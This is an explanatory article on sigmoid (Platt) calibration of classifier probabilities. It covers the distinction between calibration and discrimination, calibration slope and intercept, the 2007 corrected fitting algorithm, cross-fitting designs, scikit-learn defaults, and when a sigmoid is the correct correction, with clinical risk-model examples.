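# Sigmoid (Platt) calibration of classifier probabilities on held-out data, and its effect on clinical risk estimates

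## What it means for a predicted probability to be calibrated

A risk model is calibrated when the probabilities it predicts match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years at 20%. That figure is right if, among all the patients for whom the model predicts 20%, about 20 in 100 have a heart attack or stroke in that time. The patient's own outcome can't show this, because she will either have one or not. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of two cases that both receive a prediction of 0.7. The prediction is off by 0.3 when the event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't, yet ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if the event happens in seven of the cases. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho,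 Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, slightly more often than forecast.

Many risk models are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases with known outcomes to score new ones. Platt scaling, introduced by the computer scientist John Platt, corrects a classifier's probabilities after training. It fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable parameters, using the classifier's scores for labelled patients who were not in the training data. The curve then turns each score into a probability. Medical statisticians fit the same curve to a model's existing risk estimates and call this logistic recalibration.

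### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the scores rank patients who have the event above patients who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no patient would then seem to need major surgery.

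A small example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination, which AUC measures. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 have a true risk of 10% and 50 have a true risk of 40%, and 5 events occur in the low-risk half and 20 in the high-risk half. Model A predicts 10% and 40%, so it is calibrated, and its AUC is 0.70. Model B predicts 40% for the low-risk half and 80% for the high-risk half. Its AUC is also 0.70 because it ranks the patients in the same order, but its predicted risks are far too high. Model C predicts 25% for everybody. It is calibrated because 25 of the 100 patients have the event, but its AUC is 0.5 because every patient gets the same prediction.

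Real models can also have similar AUCs but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation of two British cardiovascular models on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while the NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A reader who saw only the AUCs would have picked the wrong model. Yet *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of AI models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only 9 of 45 studies.

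### Log-odds, intercept and slope

Statisticians usually describe miscalibration on the scale of log-odds, also called the logit. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 - p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has -1.39, 80% has +1.39 and 1% has -4.60. Log-odds can take any value, so a correction on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. Predictions of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) limits all predictions to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before any calculation.

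On this scale a straight line can summarise how the observed frequencies relate to the predictions:

logit(observed frequency) = a × logit(predicted probability) + b

Logistic regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds fits the line a × logit(p) + b, where a is the calibration slope and b is the calibration intercept. Logistic recalibration uses the same line to correct each prediction p, replacing it with p_cal = sigmoid(a × logit(p) + b), where the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 needs no correction of this kind.

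The table gives the frequency that doctors would observe behind predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% under three faults.

| Fault | Slope a | Intercept b | Observed when 20% predicted | When 50% predicted | When 80% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks too high overall | 1 | -0.69 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Risks too extreme (overconfident) | 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Risks too modest (underconfident) | 2 | 0 | 6% | 50% | 94% |

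An intercept of -0.69 halves every patient's odds. A slope of 0.5 makes predictions less extreme, and a slope of 2 makes them more extreme. Predicted risks can also be too low overall, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues found for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, its AUC was 0.91 and its slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but its intercept was 0.81. With a shift of that size, a prediction of 10% corresponds to an observed frequency of about 20%.

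Researchers compute the calibration intercept in two ways, so published values need careful reading. One way is to hold the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. The documentation for the R package CalibrationCurves describes doing this by entering the predicted log-odds as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. This intercept shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. The other way is to estimate the intercept and slope together. The intercept is then the log-odds that the fitted line assigns to a prediction of 50%, which may be far from most patients' predicted risks.

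Suppose a model predicts 2% for half of its patients and 18% for the rest, and the observed frequencies are 5% and 15%. The average prediction and the event rate (the share of patients who have the event) are both 10%, so the calibration intercept with the slope held at 1 is exactly 0. When the slope and intercept are estimated together, the slope is 0.51 and the intercept is -0.96. This negative intercept does not mean that the model overestimates risk in general.

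Both ways of estimating the calibration intercept are in current clinical use. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) holds the slope at 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits the slope and intercept together and interprets a negative intercept as overall overprediction, which is reliable only when the slope is near 1. It also compares the mean prediction with the event rate, which is a better measure of overall overprediction. Platt scaling needs the joint fit because it uses both the slope and the intercept.

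### Four levels of calibration

A model can pass one test of calibration and fail a stricter one. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the event rate.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.
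- Moderate calibration: among patients with any given predicted risk, the observed frequency equals that risk.
- Strong calibration: the observed frequency equals the predicted risk for every combination of the patient characteristics in the model.

The patient with the 20% risk was relying on moderate calibration. Weak calibration would not be enough for her, because a line can fit well on average while the true curve bends around it. In one simulation in the hierarchy paper, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the model used the raw value. On the 10,000 simulated patients used to fit the model, the intercept and slope were perfect, but the smoothed calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal. Logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood always has a calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 on its own training data, even when the model is wrong in other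 ways. The slope on new data also gives little assurance by itself. Richard Stevens and Katrina Poppe, in an abstract for the 2020 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, reported that 17 of 33 validation papers used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

A moderately calibrated model can still be wrong about individual patients. If half the patients with a 20% prediction are smokers with a true risk of 30%, and the others are non-smokers with a true risk of 10%, the prediction matches the group's average risk but no patient's own risk. Strong calibration would rule this out if smoking is one of the model's predictors, but hardly any study can establish it. The hierarchy paper tested for it with four predictors of three values each, which gives 81 combinations. A model with the correct form that learned from 10,000 patients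 still did not match the frequencies of individual combinations in 10,000 others, and the match became near perfect only with 10 million patients in each set. The paper recommends aiming for moderate calibration. That too is hard to confirm, as *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes, because numerical predictors often give each patient a unique predicted risk.

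Logistic recalibration corrects the calibration intercept and slope (weak calibration), but it achieves moderate calibration only if the miscalibration is linear on the log-odds scale. It does not change the AUC as long as the slope is positive, because the patients stay in the same order.

### Scores for predicted probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Confident errors increase log loss sharply. An event predicted at 1% has a loss of 4.6, and an event predicted at 0 has an infinite loss. Lower is better for both measures, and predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score on each.

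Expected calibration error (ECE) and the integrated calibration index (ICI) measure calibration alone. The ECE is the average gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. The ICI uses a smoothed curve of the outcomes instead of bins. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index* defines it as the mean absolute difference between each patient's prediction and the curve. The choice of bins or smoother affects the result.

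For the three models in the earlier example the scores are as follows.

| Model | Predictions | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% and 40% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| B | 40% and 80% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.290 | 0.803 |
| C | 25% for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |

Model B, which ranks patients usefully, has a worse Brier score than model C, which does not rank them at all. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how scores of this type split into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which comes from giving the same prediction to patients with different outcomes. Model B's Brier score of 0.290 consists of 0.125 calibration loss and 0.165 refinement loss. Its predicted odds are exactly six times those of model A, so a sigmoid with slope 1 and intercept -1.79 turns it into model A and removes all of the calibration loss. No recalibration that gives the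 two groups different predictions can change the refinement loss.

Brier scores from different populations are not comparable. Predicting the event rate for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the patients have the event and about 0.01 when 1% do.

### Why models become miscalibrated

Overfitting is the most common explanation. A model that is too complex for its data learns chance patterns along with real ones, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme. Even a simple model can be too complex for a small sample. In the hierarchy paper, a logistic regression of exactly the right form, with only four predictors, was trained on 100 simulated patients and had a calibration slope of 0.80 on 10,000 new ones. When it was trained on 10,000 patients, the slope was 1.00.

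The training objective can also cause miscalibration. Neural networks usually learn by minimising log loss against labels of 0 and 1. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes how, when the data are finite and the network is flexible enough to separate the training cases almost completely, further training keeps lowering the loss by driving outputs towards 0 and 1. Classes that overlap in reality may still look separable in the sample because the rare ambiguous cases happen to be missing. Other classifiers are not designed to output probabilities. A support vector machine, for which Platt designed his method, outputs a signed distance from the boundary between the classes.

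A model's size and flexibility do not fully explain how well calibrated it is. Lane cites a proof that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters, and a comparison in which recent neural networks, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. The type of model does not reliably predict miscalibration, so a developer has to measure it.

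A model that was calibrated at the hospital where it was built can be miscalibrated elsewhere, most simply because the event rate differs. By Bayes' theorem, a patient's odds are the odds in the population multiplied by a factor for the patient's own findings. If the event rate falls from 30% to 10% and the factor for each set of findings stays the same, every patient's odds are multiplied by 0.26. A prediction of 30% should then be 10%, and a prediction of 50% should be 21%. On the log-odds scale, this correction has an intercept of -1.35 and a slope of 1.

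Calibration can also worsen over time. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, recount how EuroSCORE, a score for patients about to have cardiac surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred, as patients and practice changed. Treatment can affect calibration too. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the Pooled Cohort Equation (PCE), a cardiovascular risk model, overestimated risk overall in a US cohort, but that its estimates were close to the observed risk in most groups of patients who took no statins.

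The event rate is seldom the only thing that changes when a model is applied to a new population. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* found that, in 63,845 Chinese men, observed events came to 65% of what the PCE predicted and the calibration slope was also 0.65, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed in a population where 31% had the disease and then applied to an Austrian one where 44% did. Its predictions there were too high and too extreme, with an intercept of -1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the higher event rate alone would be expected to make them too low.

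### Training, calibration and test data

Platt scaling needs three separate sets of labelled patients: a training set to fit the classifier, a calibration set used only to fit the sigmoid, and a test set to check the result.

The sigmoid needs to be fitted on data that the classifier was not trained on. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports networks whose ECE was near zero on their training data but which were severely overconfident on test data. A sigmoid fitted to those training predictions would be close to the identity, so risk estimates for new patients would remain overconfident.

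The patients used to fit the sigmoid cannot also be used to test its calibration. The sigmoid is itself a small logistic regression, so the corrected predictions for those patients have a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 by construction, even if there were only 30 patients and the fitted parameters are mostly noise. Where the test patients come from matters as much as keeping them separate. A random sample of the development hospital's records shares that hospital's event rate, so testing on it cannot show that the predicted risks will be too high at a clinic where the disease is rarer.

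Setting patients aside for calibration or testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when events are scarce. Cross-fitting reduces this problem by training several copies of the classifier, each without a different part of the data, and fitting the sigmoid on each copy's predictions for the patients it was not trained on.

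## How the sigmoid map is fitted

John Platt designed his correction for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. An SVM gives each case a score f, which is 0 on the boundary between the classes and +1 or -1 at the edges of the margin. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, but a score of 1.7 does not correspond to any particular probability. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (1999), Platt wanted probabilities because a classifier often makes only a small part of a larger decision, and people need to know how likely each class is to weigh costs against benefits or combine the outputs of several classifiers.

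Other researchers had already tried to obtain probabilities from support vector machines (SVMs). Grace Wahba trained classifiers directly on a penalised likelihood, which yields probabilities but loses the SVM's sparseness, meaning that predictions no longer depend only on the training cases at or inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. Vladimir Vapnik fitted a sum of cosine terms, which required solving a linear system for every new case. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani assumed that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance. This leads to a sigmoid, but they fixed its midpoint at f = 0, which left only one adjustable parameter. If each class has its own variance, a higher score can mean a lower probability past some point.

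Platt looked at the distributions of real SVM scores and found them far from normal and roughly exponential. Suppose the density of scores among events grows in proportion to exp(cf), and the density among non-events shrinks in proportion to exp(-df). By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an event at score f are the ratio of the two densities multiplied by the overall odds, which comes to a constant times exp((c + d)f). The log-odds are therefore a straight line in f, and the probability is

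P(event | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

A is negative when higher scores mean higher risk. In the slope and intercept notation, a = -A and b = -B.

On Platt's three test data sets, an SVM with a sigmoid stayed sparse and gave probabilities about as good as those of a classifier trained on a penalised likelihood. Neither approach was consistently better. These results support using the sigmoid for SVMs, but the method still assumes that the log-odds are a linear function of the classifier's score. According to *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, this assumption does not necessarily hold for other classifiers.

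### The algorithm and its softened targets

The procedure has four steps, and none of them changes the classifier.

1. Score labelled patients who were not in the training data, and pair each score fᵢ with the patient's outcome.
2. Replace the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly softened targets tᵢ.
3. Find the A and B that minimise the log loss F = -Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 - tᵢ) log(1 - pᵢ)], where pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(Afᵢ + B)).
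4. Put each new patient's score through the same formula with the same A and B.

Without step 2, the fit is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only predictor. If the calibration set has N+ events and N- non-events, the softened target is (N+ + 1) / (N+ + 2) for an event and 1 / (N- + 2) for a non-event. With 20 events and 180 non-events, the targets are 21/22 = 0.955 and 1/182 = 0.0055.

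Platt used these values to keep the sigmoid from overfitting. They come from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 20 events in 20 cases, for example, the estimated probability of another event is 21/22 rather than 1. The targets therefore lie between 0 and 1, and get closer to those limits as the number of cases grows.

The softening matters most when the scores separate the two groups completely. Suppose all 20 events score +1 and all 180 non-events score -1. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper sigmoid always has a lower loss, so the fit has no finite solution and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. With the softened targets, the loss is lowest at A = -4.12 and B = 1.08, which gives events a probability of 95.5% and non-events 0.55%.

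At the minimum of the loss, the average fitted probability equals the average target, which is 10.04% here although the event rate is 10%. With only 2 events and 18 non-events, the event rate is still 10%, but the average target is 12%. On the calibration set, the corrected predictions therefore have a calibration intercept close to 0 and a slope close to 1, whereas with plain labels these values would be exact.

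### Why the fit has one answer

A sigmoid with two parameters is simple enough that its fitting problem has a complete solution. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, worked it out. The gradient of the loss, meaning its rate of change in each parameter, is

∂F/∂A = Σ fᵢ (tᵢ - pᵢ)

∂F/∂B = Σ (tᵢ - pᵢ)

At the minimum of the log loss, its derivatives with respect to A and B are both zero. The condition for B makes the average probability equal the average target. Given that, the condition for A makes the remaining errors uncorrelated with the score, so changing the slope A would not reduce the loss.

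The second derivatives form a 2 × 2 matrix, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. Writing wᵢ for pᵢ(1 - pᵢ), its entries are

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Σ wᵢfᵢ² | Σ wᵢfᵢ |
| **B** | Σ wᵢfᵢ | Σ wᵢ |

If this matrix is positive semi-definite everywhere, the loss is convex and has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is positive semi-definite if its diagonal entries and determinant are never negative. The diagonal entries here are sums of terms that cannot be negative. The determinant is (Σ wᵢfᵢ²)(Σ wᵢ) - (Σ wᵢfᵢ)², which equals the squared total weight times the weighted variance of the scores. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if every patient has the same score. Otherwise the loss curves upwards in all directions and can have only one lowest point.

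A convex loss can still have no minimum, as the separated example with plain labels showed. Lin and colleagues' proof that a minimum exists relies on softening the labels. Because every target then lies strictly between 0 and 1, a patient's loss grows without limit as their fitted probability approaches 0 or 1, and this stops A and B from going to infinity.

### The 2007 repair

Platt published pseudocode with his method, and Lin and colleagues found three faults in it. The first was a bug in the loop that added up the loss. The loop reused the last assigned target for every patient instead of each patient's own, so the program measured its progress with an incorrect loss.

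The arithmetic was also prone to numerical errors. The exponential becomes too large for a computer to store when Af + B is large. When Af + B is very negative, p is so close to 1 that computing 1 - p loses precision. For example, with f = 1, A = -64 and B = 0, 1 - p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, but subtracting in double precision gives 0. Platt's code then replaced the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, with -200, when the correct value was -64.

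The remaining fault was in the search method. Platt used a Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, which comes from least-squares fitting, and cut its damping factor tenfold after each successful step and raised it tenfold after each failed one. Lin and colleagues knew of no proof that the algorithm reaches the minimum under this rule.

"A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines" replaces Platt's original fitting algorithm with Newton's method with backtracking. At each step, Newton's method uses the gradient and the Hessian to build a quadratic approximation of the loss near the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that approximation. If the full jump does not lower the loss enough, the algorithm tries half of it, then a quarter, and so on. It starts from A = 0 and B = log((N- + 1) / (N+ + 1)), which for 20 events and 180 non-events gives every patient a probability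 of 10.4%. It stops when both components of the gradient are smaller than 0.00001 in absolute value. A tiny constant added to the diagonal of the Hessian keeps it invertible even when all the scores are equal.

To avoid the arithmetic errors, the loss for each patient takes one of two equivalent forms:

- If Af + B ≥ 0, the loss is t(Af + B) + log(1 + exp(-Af - B)).
- If Af + B < 0, the loss is (t - 1)(Af + B) + log(1 + exp(Af + B)).

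Neither form subtracts a probability from 1 or takes the logarithm of 0, and the exponential never overflows.

Lin and colleagues then compared the new algorithm with Platt's, after fixing the bug in his. They trained SVMs with 110 settings on each of two public data sets, sonar and shuttle, and fitted a sigmoid to the scores each time. On sonar, both algorithms reached the same average loss, 107.78, in just under six iterations. On shuttle, Platt's algorithm produced an average of 589 overflow errors per problem, while the new one produced none. The average losses differed little, at 158.62 for Platt's algorithm and 157.83 for the new one, but on some of the shuttle problems Platt's algorithm stopped well short of a good solution. The experiment tested whether the algorithms find the minimum, not whether the probabilities were any better for new cases. LIBSVM, a popular SVM package, has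 used the new algorithm since version 2.6.

### Raw score, probability or log-odds

An SVM outputs only a raw score, but many other classifiers already output a probability, so the developer has to choose the sigmoid's input. Logistic recalibration uses the log-odds of that probability, while some software has used the probability itself. The two choices give different maps, and which one fits better depends on how the scores are distributed.

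The advantage of using the log-odds is that the sigmoid can leave a well-calibrated model's probabilities unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0. No sigmoid of the raw probability can do this. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting sigmoid of the raw probability p is roughly 1 / (1 + exp(-5.2p + 2.6)). This changes a correct prediction of 1% to 7.3%, and it can't give any patient a risk below 6.9% or above 93.1%.

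A prediction of exactly 0 must be raised to a small positive floor before it can be converted to log-odds, and the choice of floor can affect the fitted slope. Suppose a random forest predicts 0 for a patient because none of its trees votes for the event. A floor of 0.000001 gives the patient log-odds of -13.8, and a floor of 0.000000000001 gives -27.6. If that patient has the event, the fitted slope can fall sharply, by an amount that depends on the floor.

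### A worked example on the log-odds scale

Suppose a model's predictions are overconfident and somewhat too high overall, and the fit gives a = 0.6 and b = -0.5. A prediction of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, subtracting 0.5 gives 0.82, and the sigmoid turns 0.82 into a probability of 0.69. A prediction of 0.10 has log-odds of -2.20, which become -1.82, or a probability of 0.14.

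| Original prediction | Log-odds | After 0.6 × log-odds - 0.5 | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | -4.60 | -3.26 | 3.7% |
| 10% | -2.20 | -1.82 | 14% |
| 22% | -1.27 | -1.26 | 22% |
| 50% | 0 | -0.50 | 38% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.26 | 91% |

Calibration leaves a prediction unchanged when its log-odds equal b / (1 - a) = -1.25, a probability of about 22%. Predictions below this point rise and those above it fall. The uncalibrated model can therefore understate risk for its lowest-risk patients and overstate it for its highest-risk patients, even though the intercept is negative.

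Suppose a calibration set contains 100 patients with a predicted risk of 90%, of whom 69 had the event, and 100 with a predicted risk of 10%, of whom 14 had it. With only two distinct predictions, the line fitted to the plain labels passes through both observed frequencies exactly, giving a = 0.595 and b = -0.508. Platt's softened targets, which are 0.988 for the 83 events and 0.0084 for the 117 non-events, give a = 0.579 and b = -0.498. The softened fit maps 90% to 68.4% and 10% to 14.6%, both slightly closer to 50% than the observed frequencies.

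### One held-out split or cross-fitting

The scores in step 1 have to come from patients the classifier did not train on. The reason is especially clear for SVMs. Training gives many of the cases that define the boundary a score of exactly +1 or -1, but the scores of new cases will not cluster at those values. If the SVM separates its training data completely, every training event scores at least +1 and every non-event at most -1. A sigmoid fitted to these scores gives new patients with a score of +1 a probability of about 95%, even if half of them never have the event. Other overfitted classifiers have the same bias in milder form.

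Platt considered three ways to score cases the classifier was not trained on. Leave-one-out estimation retrains the classifier for every case, without that case, which takes a lot of computation. Holding out 30% of the data is simple but leaves fewer cases for training. Three-fold cross-validation trains the SVM three times, each time on two thirds of the data, and scores the remaining third, so every case gets a score. Developers now usually choose between a single held-out split and cross-fitting, which has two versions. In one, the developer fits a separate sigmoid for each copy of the classifier and averages the calibrated predictions. In the other, the developer pools all the held-out scores, fits one sigmoid to them and retrains the classifier on all the data.

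The table shows what each design does with 1,000 labelled patients, of whom 100 have the event.

| Design | Patients who train each classifier | Patients who fit each sigmoid | Prediction for a new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 30% held out | 700 (70 events) | 300 (30 events) | One classifier, one sigmoid |
| Five-fold cross-fitting, averaged | 800 (80 events) | 200 (20 events) | Average of five classifier-sigmoid pairs |
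| Five-fold cross-fitting, pooled | 800 (80 events), then 1,000 (100 events) for the final classifier | 1,000 (100 events) | One classifier, one sigmoid |

With a single split, the sigmoid corrects the exact classifier that doctors will use, and the hospital can publish one slope and one intercept. A single split is also the only design that works for a classifier somebody else has already trained. However, it leaves fewer patients for fitting both the classifier and the sigmoid, and a different random split can give noticeably different parameters.

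The averaged version of cross-fitting uses every patient to fit both the classifiers and the sigmoids, and averaging several classifiers usually makes the predictions slightly more accurate. But each sigmoid is fitted to only a fifth of the events. The averaged model can also rank patients differently from any one of the five classifiers, so its AUC can differ too. A hospital that wants to inspect the correction has to check five slopes and five intercepts.

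Pooling uses all 100 events to fit the sigmoid and leaves a single classifier, which is quicker to run. However, the sigmoid is fitted to predictions from classifiers trained on 800 patients, while the final classifier is trained on 1,000 and is probably a little less overconfident. The correction may then make its predictions slightly less extreme than they should be. This matters mainly when data are scarce, which is also when cross-fitting is most attractive.

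### What scikit-learn does by default

The usual Python tool for Platt scaling is scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*. By default, it uses the sigmoid method and the averaged version of five-fold cross-fitting. If the developer wraps an already trained classifier in *FrozenEstimator*, *CalibratedClassifierCV* fits one sigmoid to all the data it receives. It does not check that these patients are different from the training patients, so the developer has to.

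The folds have about the same share of events, but one patient's records can end up in different folds. If some patients have several admissions in the data, the developer needs to supply folds that keep each patient's records together. Otherwise the classifier will score some patients whose other records it was trained on.

scikit-learn's *sklearn/calibration.py*, the source file for this tool as it stood in July 2026, uses Platt's softened targets and the same starting values as Lin and colleagues, but minimises the loss with a general-purpose algorithm called L-BFGS-B in place of Newton's method. It raises an error if either class has fewer cases than there are folds. Five events are enough to pass that check, although each of the five sigmoids would then learn from a single event with a target of 2/3.

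Through the 1.9 series, scikit-learn fits the sigmoid on the classifier's raw decision score if it has one, and otherwise on the probability itself, without converting it to log-odds. scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), the changelog for the next release, describes this as something to fix. Version 1.10 uses the probability when a classifier provides both, and converts it to log-odds before fitting the sigmoid. According to pepy.tech's *scikit-learn*, a download statistics page, a release candidate of 1.10 came out on December 1, 2026, and 1.9.1 was the most downloaded version over the preceding quarter. Most current installations therefore still fit the sigmoid on raw probabilities for classifiers such as random forests and naive Bayes.

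An example in the software's documentation shows the difference by calibrating a naive Bayes classifier on 100 simulated cases with three-fold cross-fitting. With the old method, four of the first five cases get a probability of about 0.93 or 0.07. Such clustering is typical of a sigmoid on raw probabilities, because inputs of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same number. With the new method, the highest of the 100 calibrated probabilities is 0.989. A hospital that upgrades the software and refits its model can therefore get different risks from the same code and data, so it should note the version it used.

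### What the sigmoid leaves unchanged

A sigmoid with a positive slope does not change the ranking or the AUC. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it assumes only that the map never decreases. It can give the same probability to patients with different scores, and these ties can change the AUC.

A negative slope would reverse the ranking and turn an AUC of 0.70 into 0.30. The fitted slope can be negative by chance if the classifier is barely better than guessing and the calibration set is small, or because someone coded the outcomes the wrong way round.

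Platt scaling does not change the ranking, so it cannot fix a classifier that ranks patients badly. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of estimating whether a language model's answer is correct. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state ranked answers best, with an AUC of about 0.88, but had an ECE of 0.22. When the language model rated its own answers, the ECE was only 0.07, but the ranking was close to chance. A sigmoid could reduce the classifier's calibration error but could not improve the ranking from the model's self-ratings.

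The correction can change a patient's predicted class without changing how patients are ranked by risk. With a = 0.6 and b = -0.5, a patient at 60% moves to 44%, so a rule that acts on every patient above 50% would include this patient before the correction but not after. An original estimate of 70% becomes 50%.

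## Mathematical results: when a sigmoid is the right correction

Platt chose the sigmoid because the SVM scores he examined looked roughly exponential in each class. Other researchers have since derived the same curve from different assumptions and worked out what happens when those assumptions fail. Their results show which errors the sigmoid's two parameters can remove and which remain no matter how many labelled patients a hospital collects.

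### Normal scores with equal variances

The usual derivation assumes that scores are normally distributed in each class, with different means but the same variance. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) give it for two classes of equal size in *Beyond sigmoids*. Bayes' theorem extends it to any event rate. The log-odds of an event at score s are the log-odds of the event rate plus the logarithm of the ratio of the event density to the non-event density at s.

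Suppose the scores have a mean of 1 among patients with the event and -1 among the others, the variance is 1 in both classes, and the event rate is 10%. A normal density with variance 1 is proportional to exp(-(s - mean)²/2), so the logarithm of the ratio is

(s + 1)²/2 - (s - 1)²/2 = 2s

The s² terms cancel because the variances are equal. The log-odds of a 10% event rate are log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2, which gives

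log-odds of the event = 2s - 2.2

This is Platt's sigmoid with slope a = 2 and intercept b = -2.2. A score of 0 is equally likely in both classes, so it leaves the risk at the event rate of 10%. A score of 1 gives a risk of 45% and a score of 2 gives 86%. In general, the slope is the gap between the two class means divided by the variance. The intercept is the log-odds of the event rate minus the slope times the midpoint between the means. At an event rate of 50%, the slope would still be 2 but the intercept would be 0, and a score of 1 would give a risk of 88%.

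Many pairs of normal distributions lead to the same sigmoid. Means of 2 and -2 with a variance of 2 also give a slope of 2, but the classes overlap less, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.92 for the first pair. The fitted slope on a raw score therefore does not measure how well the classifier ranks patients.

The derivation also applies when the score is the model's own log-odds. Suppose a model is well calibrated except that overfitting has multiplied every patient's log-odds by k. The gap between the class means is then k times too large and the variance k² times too large, so a sigmoid with slope 1/k corrects the overconfidence exactly.

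### Unequal variances

If the scores are more spread out in one class than in the other, the s² terms no longer cancel. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, worked through the case of a logistic regression whose input features follow a multivariate normal distribution in each class. The model's log-odds are then normal in each class, but usually with different variances, and the correct calibration map is a quadratic function of them:

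log-odds of the event = q × s² + a × s + b

Here q = 1/(2v₀) - 1/(2v₁) and the slope is a = m₁/v₁ - m₀/v₀, where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of the scores among events, and m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance among non-events. The quadratic term disappears only if the variances are equal.

In the earlier example, raising the variance among events from 1 to 2.25 changes the log-odds to 0.278s² + 1.444s - 2.325. The table compares the two cases.

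| Score | Risk when both variances are 1 | Risk when the variance is 2.25 among events |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.004% | 2.5% |
| -2.6 | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |

With unequal variances, the risk is lowest at a score of -2.6 and rises below it, because very low scores are relatively more common among events. About 5% of patients score below -2.6. No sigmoid can follow this curve, because a sigmoid either always rises or always falls. Isotonic regression can't either, because its map never decreases.

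Berta and colleagues suggest adding a squared log-odds term with its own coefficient, and in their own benchmark this did slightly better than the two-parameter sigmoid. They also point out that temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, is right in even fewer cases. It fits a slope but fixes the intercept at 0, so the means, the variances and the event rate would have to combine to give an intercept of exactly 0.

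### What the fit really requires

Platt scaling needs the log-odds of the event to be a linear function of the score, which happens whenever the ratio of the score densities for events and non-events is an exponential function of the score. Normal scores with equal variance meet this condition, but so do other distributions. Some papers nevertheless treat normality as an assumption of the method. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), for example, describes Platt scaling as starting from normal scores with equal variance, and its effectiveness as depending strongly on that assumption.

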